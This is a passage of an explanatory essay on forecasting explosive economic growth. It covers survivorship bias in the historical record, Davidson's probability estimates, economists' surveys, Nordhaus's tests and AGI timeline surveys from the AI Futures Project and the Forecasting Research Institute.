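Long-run records overrepresent the societies that lasted. Imagine a hundred isolated societies of 1,000 people each. Half of them triple in size and keep records, and half die out without leaving any. The total population has grown by half, but the surviving records show it tripling. Archaeologists can correct some of this bias by finding what vanished groups left behind, as they did on Flinders Island. They are less likely to find traces of a small group that disappeared quickly.

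No such correction is possible for humanity as a whole. If the risk of extinction had been 1% per century, people would have had a 37% chance of surviving a hundred centuries, and at 5% the chance would have been about 0.6%. Yet in both cases, anyone alive to examine the record would find a hundred centuries without an extinction. Philosophers disagree about whether survivors can count their own survival as evidence that the risk was low.

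A forecaster should therefore base the probability of collapse on studies of particular dangers rather than on an unbroken rise in world output. Karnofsky relies on the book *The Precipice*, in which Toby Ord argues that asteroids and other natural hazards are unlikely to end civilisation, but that nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced AI pose serious risks that are very hard to quantify. Since people created most of these risks recently, even a complete record of earlier centuries would be a poor guide to them.

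### Published forecasts

Davidson combined several models with his own judgment. In 2021, he gave these probabilities for growth in world income per person over the rest of the century:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Above 30% a year for more than ten years | about 30% |
| Above 5% a year for more than twenty years, but no explosion | about 8% |
| Average of 1.5 to 5% a year | about 25% |
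| Average below 1.5% a year | about 40% |

(He rounded the figures, so they add up to slightly more than 100%.)

Slow growth is the most likely outcome in Davidson's forecast, because he expects a shortage of new researchers unless AI supplies them. He warned that on another day he might have put the probability of explosive growth at 15% or 60%. In his main text he claims only that it is above 10%. He gets this figure by multiplying a chance of over 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of over one third that it then causes explosive growth. Open Philanthropy, the foundation where he worked, summarised his forecast of slow growth as at least a 25% chance that by 2100 the world economy will double only every 50 years or so.

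Roodman and Davidson were colleagues, and Karnofsky prompted Davidson's report. All three think a wide range of futures is possible, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently.

Economists have been much more confident of steady growth. In a 2018 study, Peter Christensen and colleagues asked experts how fast world income per person would grow through 2100. Davidson reports that the combined forecast had a mean of 2.06% a year and a standard deviation of 1.12 percentage points. If the errors followed a bell curve, growth of 30% would be about 25 standard deviations above the mean, making it effectively impossible.

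The experts had seen growth figures for 1900 to 2000, and the survey did not mention earlier acceleration or advanced AI. They rated their own expertise at about six out of ten. Some statistical forecasts reach similar results because they assume

growth = μ + temporary deviations

where μ is a constant estimated from data since 1900. Such a model cannot predict a lasting acceleration, whatever happens in AI. Davidson still regards the experts' near-unanimity as the best evidence against explosive growth from this group of forecasts, since people, unlike the equation, could have allowed for a break.

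In a 2021 paper, the Nobel prize-winning economist William Nordhaus proposed seven tests for early signs of explosive growth, using American data on productivity, wages, capital and capital's share of income. Five showed no movement towards explosive growth. The other two showed movement so slow that explosive growth would not arrive until about 2100. Davidson lowered his probability of explosive growth before 2040 as a result, but not his probability for the second half of the century. That is a fair reading, because the data ended in 2014 and we do not know how much warning such tests would give.

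Forecasts of AI itself depend more on recent data. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. At that pace, time horizons would grow 40- to 64-fold in two years, which falls between the forecasts based on METR's two windows.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records, called superforecasters. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. To count as AGI, AI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. If AGI arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

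These dates are not forecasts of explosive growth. Multiplying the panel's 80% by Davidson's one third gives about 27%, close to his own 30%. But AGI might arrive too late to affect growth by 2100, and the panel's definition leaves out physical work, which machines would also have to do for the economy to produce its own workers.

### How earlier forecasts did

Forecasts that assume accelerating growth have mostly been too high. The 1960 forecast for world population failed completely, and the predicted dates for infinite output have kept moving later. Between 2000 and 2019, Roodman's median date went from 31 years away to 28. At that rate, reaching it would take another 177 years.

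Steady-growth forecasts have done better so far. In Roodman's data, world income per person grew by about 2.4% a year from 2010 to 2019, close to the 2.06% that Christensen's experts expected. This is a weak test, because the experts already knew how most of those years had turned out, and growth would also look normal at first if it were going to explode later.

Forecasts of AI have tended to err in the other direction. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A forecaster can therefore underestimate AI's capabilities and still overestimate its effect on growth. Researchers have checked the error ranges of cost forecasts for single technologies against thousands of past cases. Nobody can do that for forecasts of world output, because there is only one world economy and the forecasts run for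 decades.

Growth figures from the next few years will not do much to show which model is right either. Suppose someone assigns a 30% probability to Davidson's adjusted model and 70% to steady growth, and growth is still about 3% in 2036. The adjusted model gave explosive growth only a 10% chance of starting by then, so its probability would fall from 30% to about 28%. Roodman's equation is easier to test. It gives a 90% chance of growth above 30% by 2065, so if growth had not passed 30% by then, a forecaster who started with a 30% probability on the equation would lower it to about 4%.
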